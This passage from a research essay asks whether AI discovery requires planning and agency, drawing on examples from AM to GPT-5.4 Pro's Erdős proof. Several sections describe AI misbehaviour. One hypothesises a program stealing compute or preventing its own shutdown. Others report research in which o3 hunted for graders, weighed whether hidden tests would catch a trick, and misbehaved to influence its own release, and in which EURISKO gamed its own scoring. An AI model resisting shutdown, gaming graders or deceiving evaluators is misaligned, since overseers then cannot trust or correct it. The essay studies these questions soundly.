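Others soon matched or beat many of these results. The open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported scores on five of nine benchmarks. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications and without complex numbers. AI models that reason at length have since solved far more famous problems.

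Robert Gerbicz was one of the people who overtook AlphaEvolve, on a problem about sets of whole numbers. Mathematicians had looked for sets whose members have few different sums but many different differences. They measure success with an exponent, and the best known value was about 1.145 until AlphaEvolve raised it to 1.158 with a set of 54,265 numbers. Within weeks, Gerbicz raised it to 1.173 with a set of more than 10<sup>43,000</sup> numbers. No computer could list such a set, so he had to describe its structure and calculate from the description.

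A larger cap set or a record arrangement of spheres is a better example of a kind of object that mathematicians had already defined. It does not by itself make other problems easier, so it is not a concept by the definition used here. The programs that produce such objects are more promising, because a person can read them. While studying a problem related to cap sets, FunSearch's designers noticed that one of its programs treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They recognised a symmetry they hadn't known about, and by searching only for solutions that had it, they found a better bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of features increases.

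That symmetry made later searches easier, as a new concept should. FunSearch had found a program that used it, but people identified the symmetry and used it on larger cases. FunSearch's evaluator scored only the size of each solution, so a pattern that would help with the next problem did not add to a program's score.

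## Does hard thinking itself have to be planned?

FunSearch's designers fixed the order of its steps, so the program didn't have to choose what to work on next. People working on a hard problem make that choice constantly, as when they set themselves a smaller problem, try an approach, or drop one that no longer looks promising. The AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes, Thane Ruthenis and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen have argued that a machine would have to do much the same to get far beyond what people know, and that this would make it an agent or something close to one.

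### Byrnes on learning how to think

In 2019 Byrnes was hopeful about self-supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict hidden parts of its data from the rest. Language models get most of their training this way. Understanding biology helps a system predict how a paper will describe a treated cell under a microscope, and Byrnes argued that this stays true even after the system understands more biology than any person. He also expected that such a system, given a proof to complete and time to think, would search through its mathematical concepts, invent new ones and connect them before answering. He saw no danger in the search itself, since a program that looks for a word in a text also searches.

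By 2021 he had changed his mind. His new argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some answers come to mind at once, and a system can produce these without any training by reward.
2. Harder questions call for metacognitive strategies, such as splitting up the problem, brainstorming and giving up on dead ends.
3. A thinker has to learn these strategies by finding out which ones pay off. At a high level, breaking a problem into parts is quite similar to trying to win a video game.
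4. Learning from what pays off is reinforcement learning, so building new knowledge requires reinforcement learning.

Byrnes held this view loosely and said a recent conversation had left him confused about it. He has since given the example of a mathematician who tries a proof strategy, sees it fail, and is then less likely to try it on similar problems. Byrnes counts this as reinforcement learning in the brain and thinks people become good at mathematics by going through it countless times.

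The third step is the most doubtful, because a system might copy the strategies instead. Language models learn from a lot of text in which people set subgoals, check their work and start again. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested what later training adds to this by comparing "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, with the base models they were trained from.

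Venhoff and colleagues sorted the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 kinds by function, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a change to the base model's internal activity that steered it toward producing that kind of sentence. They then built a hybrid in which the base model generated the text and the thinking model determined only which kind of sentence to trigger and when.

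Four of the thinking models were trained with reinforcement learning. For these, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the thinking model on mathematics tests, although it nudged the base model on only 5 to 12% of the tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time). Four others were trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, and for these the hybrid closed only about 11% of the gap.

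So the reward-trained models had mostly learned when to use moves that their base models could already make. This counts against Byrnes's third step, since the base models had not learned the moves from rewards for solving problems. But it supports a narrower version of his claim, that practice with rewards teaches a system when to use each move. Some systems may not need rewards even for that, because the models trained by imitation did about as well on the tests, though their teacher had learned from rewards. All the tests had known answers, so they can't show whether the same moves are enough for a discovery.

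### What a thought is worth

Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald found a precise way to describe the decision about what to think about next. They treated a computation $c$ as an action. Its value is the amount by which it should improve the choice that follows, minus the cost of the time it takes:

$$\mathrm{Value}(c) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a U(a \mid \text{result of } c)\Bigr] - \max_a U(a) - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

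Here $U(a)$ is how good option $a$ currently looks.

Suppose a program has to commit to one of two methods for proving a theorem. Method A has a 60% chance of working. Method B relies on an unproved lemma, which the program can first test on small cases. The lemma has a 50% chance of passing. If it passes, method B has an 80% chance of working, and if it fails, method B is useless.

Without the test, method B has a 40% chance of success, so the program would choose A, which has a 60% chance. With the test, it would use B half the time, with an 80% chance, and A the other half, with a 60% chance. That averages 70%, so the test adds 10 percentage points before counting the time it takes. The test is worth doing if that time lowers the program's chance of finishing by 3 points, but not if it lowers it by 15.

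A computation has no value if it can't change the decision. Suppose another test would move method A's chance of success to either 70% or 50%. Method B's chance is 40%, so A would be the better choice either way.

Like expected information gain, this measure can fail when it is calculated only one step ahead. Suppose method B depends on two lemmas, each with a 50% chance of being true, and is certain to work if both are. Testing one lemma can raise B's chance to 50% at most, which is still below A's 60%. A program that evaluates one test at a time will therefore test neither. But testing both would raise its overall chance of success from 60% to 70%.

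The program could consider sequences of computations, but working out the best sequence can take longer than solving the problem. Russell and Wefald therefore used approximations based on looking one step ahead. To do better, a thinker needs a rule of thumb or a learned habit.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, worked out when training by reward would produce such habits. Their imaginary agent has ordinary actions, which can change the world and earn rewards, and thought actions, which change only its own mental state and earn nothing. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a factor $\gamma$, such as 0.9. In situation $s$ and mental state $\tau$, training will teach the agent to have a thought that leads to mental state $\tau'$ only if

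$$\gamma\, v(s,\tau') > q(s,\tau,a)$$

for every ordinary action $a$. The left side is the value of carrying on from the new mental state, one step later, and the right side is the value of acting now.

For example, suppose a reward of 1 is five moves away. If the agent's current habits lead away from the reward, acting on them earns nothing, while a thought that switches the agent to better habits is worth 0.59 (0.9 to the fifth power). But if the current habits already lead straight to the reward, acting at once is worth 0.66, and the thought would only delay it.

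Hanna and Corrado simulated an agent like this on a line of ten positions. After one round of improvement, it had learned to think first and then walk to the goal. After ten rounds, it walked there directly without thinking. They also proved that an agent with perfect habits would never stop to think. Thinking helps only when an agent's immediate reactions aren't good enough, as is normally the case for anyone trying to make a discovery.

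The kind of training they studied only strengthens whatever has led to reward, and has no built-in way to look ahead. Yet it can produce a system that chooses thoughts because of where they tend to lead. This is planning over thoughts, and designers don't have to build it in. But the agent needs a better set of habits to switch to, which fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that the useful moves were already in the base model.

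### Searching without judgement

A program can avoid deciding what to think about by following a fixed schedule, as Levin search does. A ready-made list of subgoals can make such a search far faster.

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with ten possible moves at each step. There are 10<sup>20</sup> sequences of moves, and a program that tries a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Now suppose the program also has a list of 1,000 possible lemmas, three of which divide the proof into four stretches of five steps each. The program can try every five-step sequence from the starting point and from each lemma, and record which other statements it reaches. There are about 100 million of these sequences, so trying them all takes about a tenth of a second. Linking the stretches into a full proof is then easy.

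This program benefits from subgoals without judging that one looks promising, and it never decides to give up on anything. So Byrnes's second step is too strong as a claim about what is possible in principle. But the program depends completely on its list, and someone or something had to come up with the three lemmas on it. If one of them is missing, the search becomes far slower, and if all three are missing, it takes 3,000 years again.

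Many programs use a method between a fixed schedule and learned judgement. AlphaZero looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which follows a fixed formula to spend most of its time on moves that have done well so far and occasionally try neglected ones. As Hanna and Corrado point out, such methods have no natural way to decide when to stop, so people usually let them run for as long as is practical. Hanna and Corrado also mention a system that learns what to think about but always thinks for the same number of steps before it acts. Such a system will often think too long about an easy problem and not long enough about a hard one.

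### Can abstraction work like perception?

The missing lemmas might come from something more like perception than planning. A strong chess player sees at a glance that a king is in danger, without deciding to look for that pattern. One critic of Byrnes argues that people's real advantage over machines is this ability to find useful abstractions in a confusing scene. AlphaZero already plans better than any person at chess. On this view, developers could train a system to understand the world, remove any part that pursues rewards, and use ordinary planning software to query the rest.

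Byrnes agrees that the brain's way of learning from rewards isn't what makes people special, but he thinks it is still necessary. Lawyers and mathematicians both have to keep learning from what works, he thinks, because a lawyer's next case always differs a little from earlier ones and a mathematician has to get used to a concept invented only yesterday. He also thinks people would struggle to find the part they needed in the system's understanding, because it would consist of millions of unlabelled parts that keep changing as the system learns.

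The mixed results of SciNet and the network built by Vafa and colleagues suggest that perception-like learning can produce a good abstraction when the data and the limits on the learner favour one. A system working alone on a new problem would have to choose the data and limits itself, and planning could help with that.

### Ruthenis on endless abstraction

Ruthenis, who first set out this argument in 2022, starts from the variety of the world. Nobody can predict what a society will do by tracking its particles, so an efficient thinker needs abstractions such as *person* and *market*, each of which follows different rules from its parts. There is also no end to such abstractions, since mathematicians keep defining new functions and astronomers keep finding new kinds of star.

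The next premise is that no fixed set of habits can cope with abstractions whose rules nobody knew in advance, so a thinker must be able to work out new habits for itself. This requires an optimiser, a process that searches for better ways of doing something, with a standard for what counts as better. Ruthenis concludes that this standard is the thinker's goal, and that the thinker is therefore an agent.

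Ruthenis illustrates this with a program that plays platform games. If the character jumps higher in some levels than in others, the program can measure the height and adjust. But suppose that in some levels jumping also fires a weapon. The program then has to avoid jumping near fragile vases, but it should jump at enemies unless there are spikes overhead. With enough such combinations, it can't memorise a response to each, so it has to work out responses by experimenting, and later by imagining what would happen. Ruthenis expects this imagining to turn into planning, which gradually replaces the program's habits because it handles unfamiliar situations better. Ruthenis describes the story as highly speculative and probably wrong in its details.

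The first two premises fit the history of concepts well. The third is also plausible, as long as "optimiser" includes something as simple as DreamCoder's search for a shorter library. The problem is the last step, from having a standard to having a goal.

### Is a score a goal?

DreamCoder uses description length to compare programs. By Ruthenis's reasoning, it would be an agent that wants its programs to be short. But it doesn't compare possible futures or act to bring about a world with shorter programs.

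Suppose that another program has to describe the pictures from a camera in as few bits as possible. If it can only rewrite its descriptions, it will look for shorter ones, and it may arrive at a useful concept such as *shadow*. A second program that can also turn the camera and predict what it will see can use far fewer bits by pointing the camera at a blank wall. Both programs are scored by the same rule, but only the second is planning over the world, because its options include actions and it chooses among them by their predicted effects.

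Ruthenis's conclusion therefore needs a further premise about what the optimiser can choose between. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), also by Ruthenis, makes the more careful claim that each step of a general thinker's reasoning must aim at some outcome, though the thinker needs no permanent goal. This is plausible, and it is close to the view that general reasoning is planning over thoughts. But an aim such as "prove this lemma" can end when the lemma is proved.

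Ruthenis still thinks nobody could build a brilliant mathematician that was unable to scheme. Inventing a new field of mathematics means learning to handle unfamiliar abstractions, and a system that can do that could also learn to handle the ones it needs to deceive people. This argument doesn't show that the system would have any reason to deceive them.

One reader replied that people had said similar things about logic, strategy games, language and art, each of which seemed to require a general core of intelligence until engineers found a way to build that ability without one. Ruthenis suspected in 2023 that language models could produce only variations on what people already knew. AI models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so either they have the general core or useful new ideas don't require it. These results don't refute the theory, because Ruthenis allowed for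 a weak form of general intelligence that people might fail to notice. But they make it harder to argue that a system is either useless for research or an immediate threat.

### Benson-Tilsen on independent investigation

Benson-Tilsen (posting as tsvibt, 2023) makes the argument more tentatively. To gain a lot of new understanding, a mind has to investigate unfamiliar situations on its own, and that kind of investigation "maybe can't be separated out from agency". Even a little strategic thinking might then be enough to make the mind try to reshape the world.

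His best example is the idea of truth in general. He thinks an agent free to explore any subject would come to treat truth as a topic in its own right, because the idea is useful for almost any purpose. He asks how else this could happen, but leaves the question open.

Evolution and groups of people can also discover new concepts, though evolution is very slow. Benson-Tilsen correctly points out that nobody could easily have extracted group theory from the scattered work that came before it, but no single investigator had to explore all of mathematics freely. Each of the mathematicians involved was an agent, but none needed a plan that covered the whole discovery.

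Benson-Tilsen also uses "agent" more loosely than this report does, to mean a mind that has large effects on the world. A program that only proves theorems could have large effects if engineers used its proofs, even if it never chose a step because of those effects. This broader meaning may explain some of the connection he sees between discovery and agency.

In another essay from the same year, tsvibt argues that a strong mind would stop working if it stopped being creative. Applying an old idea to a new case means adapting it, and small adaptations add up. Early scribes who had no sign for a word sometimes used the sign for another word that sounded similar. Each time, they were only solving a small spelling problem, but over the centuries these solutions led to new writing systems.

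A commenter replied that today's neural networks already separate the two, because they do a lot of reasoning and then throw it away. Benson-Tilsen answered that even when language models perform well, they don't do something crucial that people do when they use language. If the commenter is right, discarding the reasoning is also a safeguard, because a system that keeps nothing from one problem to the next has little chance to pursue a long plan. The safeguard would weaken if developers gave the system a lasting memory so that its discoveries could build on one another.

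### From thoughts to the world

None of the three arguments proves that planning one's thoughts is necessary in principle, but together they make a good case that it makes hard thinking much more efficient. The safety question is whether a system that plans its thoughts will also start to plan how to affect the world.

One reason to expect a program that plans its thinking to also plan actions in the world is that both use the same skills. Setting subgoals and abandoning dead ends, for example, are as useful for a burglary as for a proof. Another reason is that the program thinks on a computer, so actions in the world can affect its thinking. Suppose that a program has a 70% chance of proving a theorem in the time it has, and would have a 90% chance with twice as much. By Russell and Wefald's measure, getting the extra time is worth up to 20 percentage points. If the program can request more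 time, steal it or prevent someone from switching off the computer, each of those actions could score better than continuing to work on the proof.

AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Staying switched on and gaining more resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may try to do both. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes predicts that a future superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefits it, unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. He expects this even though people and current language models mostly behave much better.

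The formal case for instrumental convergence covers less than this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the best-known theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simple example, an agent can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left, or shut down. The room on the right leaves the most options open and shutting down leaves none, so for most goals the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. But Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise concludes that the argument needs strong extra premises to predict a catastrophe.

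The theorems also assume an agent that is already choosing between states of the world. A program that only chooses the next line of a proof does not face that choice. Its goal of finishing the proof could give it a reason to take over more machines only if it represented its computer as something it could affect and had some way of affecting it.

Planning may also be less of a single skill than these arguments assume. People seem to learn many of their planning habits from others, one area at a time. Someone who can plan a proof months ahead may never have thought to order a cake a week ahead. If machines are similar, practice at mathematics would not automatically make them good at planning a burglary. This is less reassuring for language models, though, because their training text describes plans of every kind.

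Benson-Tilsen himself mentions a case where the danger seems limited. If a search has a single answer that anyone can verify, people can use the answer without understanding how the search found it. He adds that this assumes a perfect implementation. A correct proof remains correct even if the program schemed to get it, but checking the proof would not reveal whether the program had also copied itself onto another computer.

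### What happens to models that learn to reason

Researchers can now test directly whether planning over thoughts tends to turn into planning over the world, because many models learn to reason through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. If it does, such training should make models more inclined to seek power or resist control.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this at 16 stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly available model. At each stage, they gave the model the same 76 tasks on themes such as avoiding shutdown, hacking and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether each answer expressed that kind of reasoning.

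| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The share rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell well below its starting point. A larger model in the same family also ended lower, at 22.4%, down from 35.5% after the imitation stage. This is evidence against a steady spread from reasoning about mathematics to seeking power.

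The result has some weaknesses. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also limited every answer to 1,024 tokens. If the later models used more of those tokens for preliminary thinking, some of their answers may have been cut off before they included anything incriminating. A written answer to a hypothetical question is also only indirect evidence of what a model would do.

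*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 OpenAI post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, reports a different kind of change in the reasoning model o3. Over part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, o3 reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded and who might be watching. In one programming task, it considered whether there were hidden tests that would catch a trick. It sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader.

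Longer reasoning does not explain why the model thought about graders more, since the increase also appeared in a task where the length of the reasoning barely changed. Nobody had asked the model to do this, but training a system to choose useful thoughts would strengthen the habit, because guessing what the grader will reward is often useful. The grader is outside the problem, so the model's planning had begun to extend beyond the mathematics or the code.

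It did not extend to a general tendency to misbehave. Schoen and Nitishinskaya closely examined a few tests that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by falsifying a record or lying to a safety board. In the lying test, the rate of misbehaviour was high throughout, with no significant overall change. They found no sign that the model had adopted a villainous character. In one test, however, the model learned that a high score would stop its developers from releasing it. It misbehaved in 1.7% of cases late in the reinforcement learning and in 10.8% by the time of release, and its reasons appeared to include the effect on its own release. This was the closest these tests came to showing planning over the world. But the increase came after the training for reasoning, so that training can't be the whole explanation.

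A model can think about a grader without acting to please it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell the two apart. At several points in o3's training, they made two copies of the model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned from invented articles that graders reward a certain style of code and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

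This gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. When the articles set the user against OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, stray text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

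*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar shift from direct instructions towards hints about reward. The model often recognised that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend, but still chose the wrong action. This makes the behaviour look less cunning.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to a goal. A critic quoted in *models may behave differently in graded episodes* says that Anthropic's Claude Opus acts more as if it has an "overpowering urge" than as if it wants to satisfy anyone. A defender of the OpenAI research replies that the experiment with opposite beliefs shows models adapting to what they think the grader wants. The defender has the better evidence for o3, because an urge to write code in one style would not reverse when the model's beliefs about the grader did. But Højmark and colleagues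 acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, and only the second would need a plan that lasts beyond the task.

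## What have AI systems that search, experiment and reason discovered?

Systems that have found something that wasn't programmed into them are better evidence about discovery than tests with known answers. Programmers have built such systems since the 1970s, and the early ones are easiest to understand because people wrote their rules by hand.

### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, explored elementary mathematics without being given a theorem to prove. Lenat supplied it with about a hundred concepts from set theory, such as *set* and *union*, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM kept an agenda of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it. It scored each task based on the reasons for doing it and always did the one with the highest score. The heuristics then added new tasks to the agenda.

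Many of the heuristics were about what makes a concept interesting. One was to look at the cases where a function gives an extreme result. After AM reached whole numbers and their divisors, this heuristic led it to numbers with very few divisors. Numbers with exactly three divisors, such as 4, 9 and 25, are all squares, and their square roots have exactly two divisors, which is how AM reached the prime numbers. It then conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

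AM rediscovered the concept of *prime number*, which was more than two thousand years old. It also singled out numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat had not heard of these, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915.

AM falls between two of the five grades. It resembles a program with a fixed rule for choosing experiments, because its method of scoring tasks never changed. But it also chose what to think about next, and it did some tasks to help with others, such as looking for examples to test a conjecture. It was therefore planning over thoughts, but with hand-written rules instead of learned habits.

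After a while AM stopped finding good concepts. *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (Lenat and John Seely Brown, 1984) traces both the success and the stall to the programming language Lisp. AM made new concepts by making small edits to the Lisp definitions of old ones. One definition tests whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items, then the rest the same way. If an edit removes the comparison of items, the new definition tests only whether the lists are equally long, which is close to the idea of number. Many concepts in elementary mathematics have Lisp definitions this short, so a small edit often produced another sensible concept. As AM's definitions grew longer, most edits produced nonsense. AM's heuristics also suited sets better than numbers, and it had no way to write new heuristics.

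Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna were more critical in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984). They found that Lenat's account of the program was often too vague for readers to reconstruct how it had reached its main results, and that some rules looked tailored to a single discovery. AM therefore can't show how much general heuristics would discover on their own. Lenat and Brown's explanation also supports this conclusion, because Lenat had chosen a language in which a small edit could produce the concept of *number*.

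Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also change its heuristics. Random edits to heuristics written in Lisp were mostly useless, so Lenat designed a new language in which small edits made sense. In 1981 he entered EURISKO in a tournament for a war game whose players design fleets of spaceships. It simulated many battles and settled on a fleet of almost a hundred slow, heavily armed ships, which won. It won again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat had sorted through its results along the way, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%.

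With a person's help, EURISKO reached the grade of learned planning over thoughts, because it learned which lines of thought were productive. EURISKO's fleet was a new and successful design, but it was not a new concept because people could not use it to solve other problems. EURISKO also found a flaw in its own scoring. One of its heuristics got a high score by adding its own name to the lists of creators for other heuristics that had done well.

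### Adam the robot scientist

Unlike AM and EURISKO, which did no laboratory work, a robot called Adam ran its own experiments on yeast (Ross King and colleagues, *The Automation of Science*, 2009). Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions but did not know which genes produce the enzymes responsible. King's team gave Adam a logical model of yeast metabolism, a database of genes from other organisms, and a freezer full of yeast strains that each lacked one gene.

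If another organism had a known gene for a reaction, Adam looked for a similar gene in yeast. It then predicted which nutrients would change the growth of a strain without that gene, and grew the strain to check. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence.

In a 2004 study, an earlier version of the robot chose experiments with a formula that weighed their cost against how well they would separate the remaining hypotheses. This cost about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Adam is therefore an example of the third grade. It acted on the physical world, but had no aims there beyond measuring the next growth curve. Its findings were new to science, but King's team had given it a language that already included *gene*, *enzyme* and *this gene encodes that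 enzyme*.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so any chess concepts it has did not come from people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have. They compared positions along the line of play AlphaZero chose with positions along lines it considered and rejected, and looked for a pattern of internal activity that separated the two.

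Most such patterns are useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. They trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that showed each pattern, and kept the pattern only if this version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games and dropped patterns already common in human play.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles built from the remaining patterns, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles. With four players and a handful of puzzles each, some of the improvement could be luck or practice.

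The patterns found in AlphaZero come closer to new concepts than anything in AM or Adam. They can be used to sort positions and predict good moves, and people can learn them from a machine. But nobody has a short definition of them, and many seem to be unusual mixtures of ideas that chess players already had. AlphaZero reached them by learned planning over thoughts, in a game where most of the skill is planning ahead, and people had to pick them out and make them teachable.

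### Demski and Wyeth's question

Language models contain far more knowledge than these systems, so it was puzzling that for several years they seemed to discover so little. In early 2025 Cole Wyeth wrote that they had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any science. But the AI safety researcher Abram Demski had heard a rumour that a chemist stuck on a synthesis had asked a language model for help and got a probable explanation of the problem and a suggested change that worked. The chemist reportedly could not find the idea anywhere else, even knowing what to look for. Demski asked whether anyone could confirm the story or offer a better example.

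The replies show how hard it was to find a clear case. Someone proposed FunSearch's cap set, but that had depended on an outside evaluator. Google's "co-scientist" gave a team of biologists five hypotheses, one of which matched their unpublished result, but another reader found that the team had published a related finding and given it to the system. Language models contributed a conjecture and an elegant proof of it to a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, but the three mathematicians had already proved it themselves and had picked the elegant proof out of many wrong ones.

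One reader argued that this last case deserved more credit, because mathematicians also think up several half-baked ideas and reject most of them. If a model supplies the ideas and a person rejects most of them, the reader said, they have had the insight together. Wyeth said the example changed his view slightly. He also said a clear standard would be proving an open conjecture that nobody had constructed for the purpose.

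Language models met that standard in 2026. Quanta Magazine describes a proof about one of Paul Erdős's problems as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians improved on it within weeks, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. The case with the best public record is another Erdős problem, number 1196.

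### A random walk through the whole numbers

A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if none of them divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers from 101 to 200. To measure the size of such a set $A$, mathematicians add up

$$f(A) = \sum_{a \in A} \frac{1}{a \log a}$$

Erdős showed in 1935 that this total can't exceed a fixed limit. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in the set is at least $x$, the total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as $x$ grows. Jared Duker Lichtman had lowered the limit for sets of large numbers to about 1.399.

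In April 2026 Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* (The Decoder), the model found a proof in about 80 minutes and spent another 30 writing it up. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Price and Lichtman, turned the idea behind the proof into a general method.

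One version of the argument starts with a random walk that begins at 1 and keeps multiplying by whole numbers chosen at random. Every number it visits divides all the later ones, so it can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. If the walk visits every large number $n$ with a probability close to $1/(n \log n)$, the conjecture follows.

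The difficulty is to find a walk with those probabilities. It is easier to describe one in reverse, as a rule for stepping down from a number to one of its divisors. Earlier work had implicitly used the rule "divide by the largest prime factor". The new rule divides $n$ by $q$ with probability

$$\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log n}$$

where $\Lambda(q)$, the von Mangoldt function, equals $\log p$ if $q$ is a power of the prime $p$ and zero otherwise. For any $n$, the values of $\Lambda$ for all its divisors add up to exactly $\log n$, so the probabilities add up to 1. This is another way of expressing the fact that each number has only one factorisation into primes.

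| Step down from 12 | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 2, giving 6 | 0% | 28% |
| Divide by 3, giving 4 | 100% | 44% |
| Divide by 4, giving 3 | 0% | 28% |

Under the old rule, the upward walk visits a large number $n$ with a probability of about $0.56/(n \log P)$, where $P$ is the largest prime factor of $n$. Since $P$ can be as large as $n$ itself, the only guarantee is about $0.56/(n \log n)$, which limits the total to 1/0.56, or about 1.78. Lichtman's 1.399 came from refining this approach. Under the new rule, the probability is

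$$\frac{1}{n \log n}\left(1 - \frac{1.15}{\log n} + \dots\right)$$

The correction in brackets fades as $n$ grows, so the limit on the total approaches 1, as the conjecture requires.

### Was the new walk a new concept?

The parts were already known. Number theorists have used the von Mangoldt function since the nineteenth century, and combinatorics textbooks contain the argument that a random chain can meet a primitive set at most once. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Tao, 2026) nevertheless calls the change of rule the "key innovation". Earlier approaches tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new one uses all the prime factors.

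The new walk meets the definition of a genuinely new concept mainly because it proved useful beyond problem 1196, even if mostly to specialists. It settled three open conjectures about primitive sets and chains of divisors, and it gave a shorter proof of a theorem that had been Lichtman's best-known result. Other mathematicians extended the method to polynomials and permutations. Bloom's *Erdős Problem #858* records its use on a related question, though that took a long exchange between a person and several copies of GPT-5.4 Pro.

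People deserve some of the credit, though Alexeev and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof for problem 1196 on its own, and that a similar run solved another of the conjectures, number 1217. For the shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem, people contributed the step-down rule and suggested the key inequalities. Tao notes that the model's proof did not present the idea as a random walk of this kind, so people supplied the framework that made it easy to reuse. He calls this digesting a proof, which is still slow and needs experts even when finding and checking the proof takes only hours.

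Outside opinion ranged from delight to mild interest. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quotes Lichtman, who compared the result to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Daniel Litt, a mathematician who has criticised the hype about AI, called the result "reasonably interesting", which he would not say of earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

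The model received a question in text and returned a proof, without acting on anything outside its own computation. This is strong evidence that a discovery of this kind does not require planning actions in the world.

### Did the model plan its way there?

OpenAI publishes only a summary of the model's reasoning. Mathematicians discussed it on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, a page for sharing work on the problem. Early on, the model took up the idea of a random chain with the right chance of reaching each number. Halfway through, it dropped the idea, tried quite different approaches and looked for counterexamples, then later returned to it. Dropping and resuming approaches is metacognition, which puts the model in the grade of learned planning over thoughts.

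However, the summary omits the most interesting step, the introduction of the von Mangoldt function. One participant wanted to know where the function came from and why the model kept that idea when it discarded so many others. Another tried to reconstruct the step with a related model. Once the proof required certain weights to add up neatly, that model strongly tended to choose $\log n$ as the total, and the von Mangoldt function is the natural way to get it. If the original run went the same way, the new concept came from a local repair, much as Maxwell's idle wheels did.

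The participant who had asked about the function also suspected luck. People had tried thousands of runs on Erdős's problems and mostly reported the successes, so perhaps the model had no strategy and one run in many happened to work. Repeating the run could test this. The research group Arb Research gave problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro ten more times and asked it not to search the internet. Eight of the runs produced a claimed proof, each taking between 38 and 67 minutes.

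This makes luck an unlikely explanation. Almost all the runs used a random chain, although none used the von Mangoldt rule as centrally as the first proof did. Two built their chain from random clocks, one for each possible prime factor. This led to a further construction that Tao thinks may be worth studying for its own sake. The runs reached similar versions of one idea, as the several inventors of the mathematical group did.

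The reruns don't show how much planning was involved. A primitive set is an example of an antichain in combinatorics, and there is a standard method for antichains that uses random chains, but specialists in number theory had followed a different tradition since 1935. The model may have recognised the type of problem without planning. If so, broad knowledge gave it the initial idea, and it needed planning over thoughts mainly to turn that idea into a complete proof.

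### Hundreds of theorems at once

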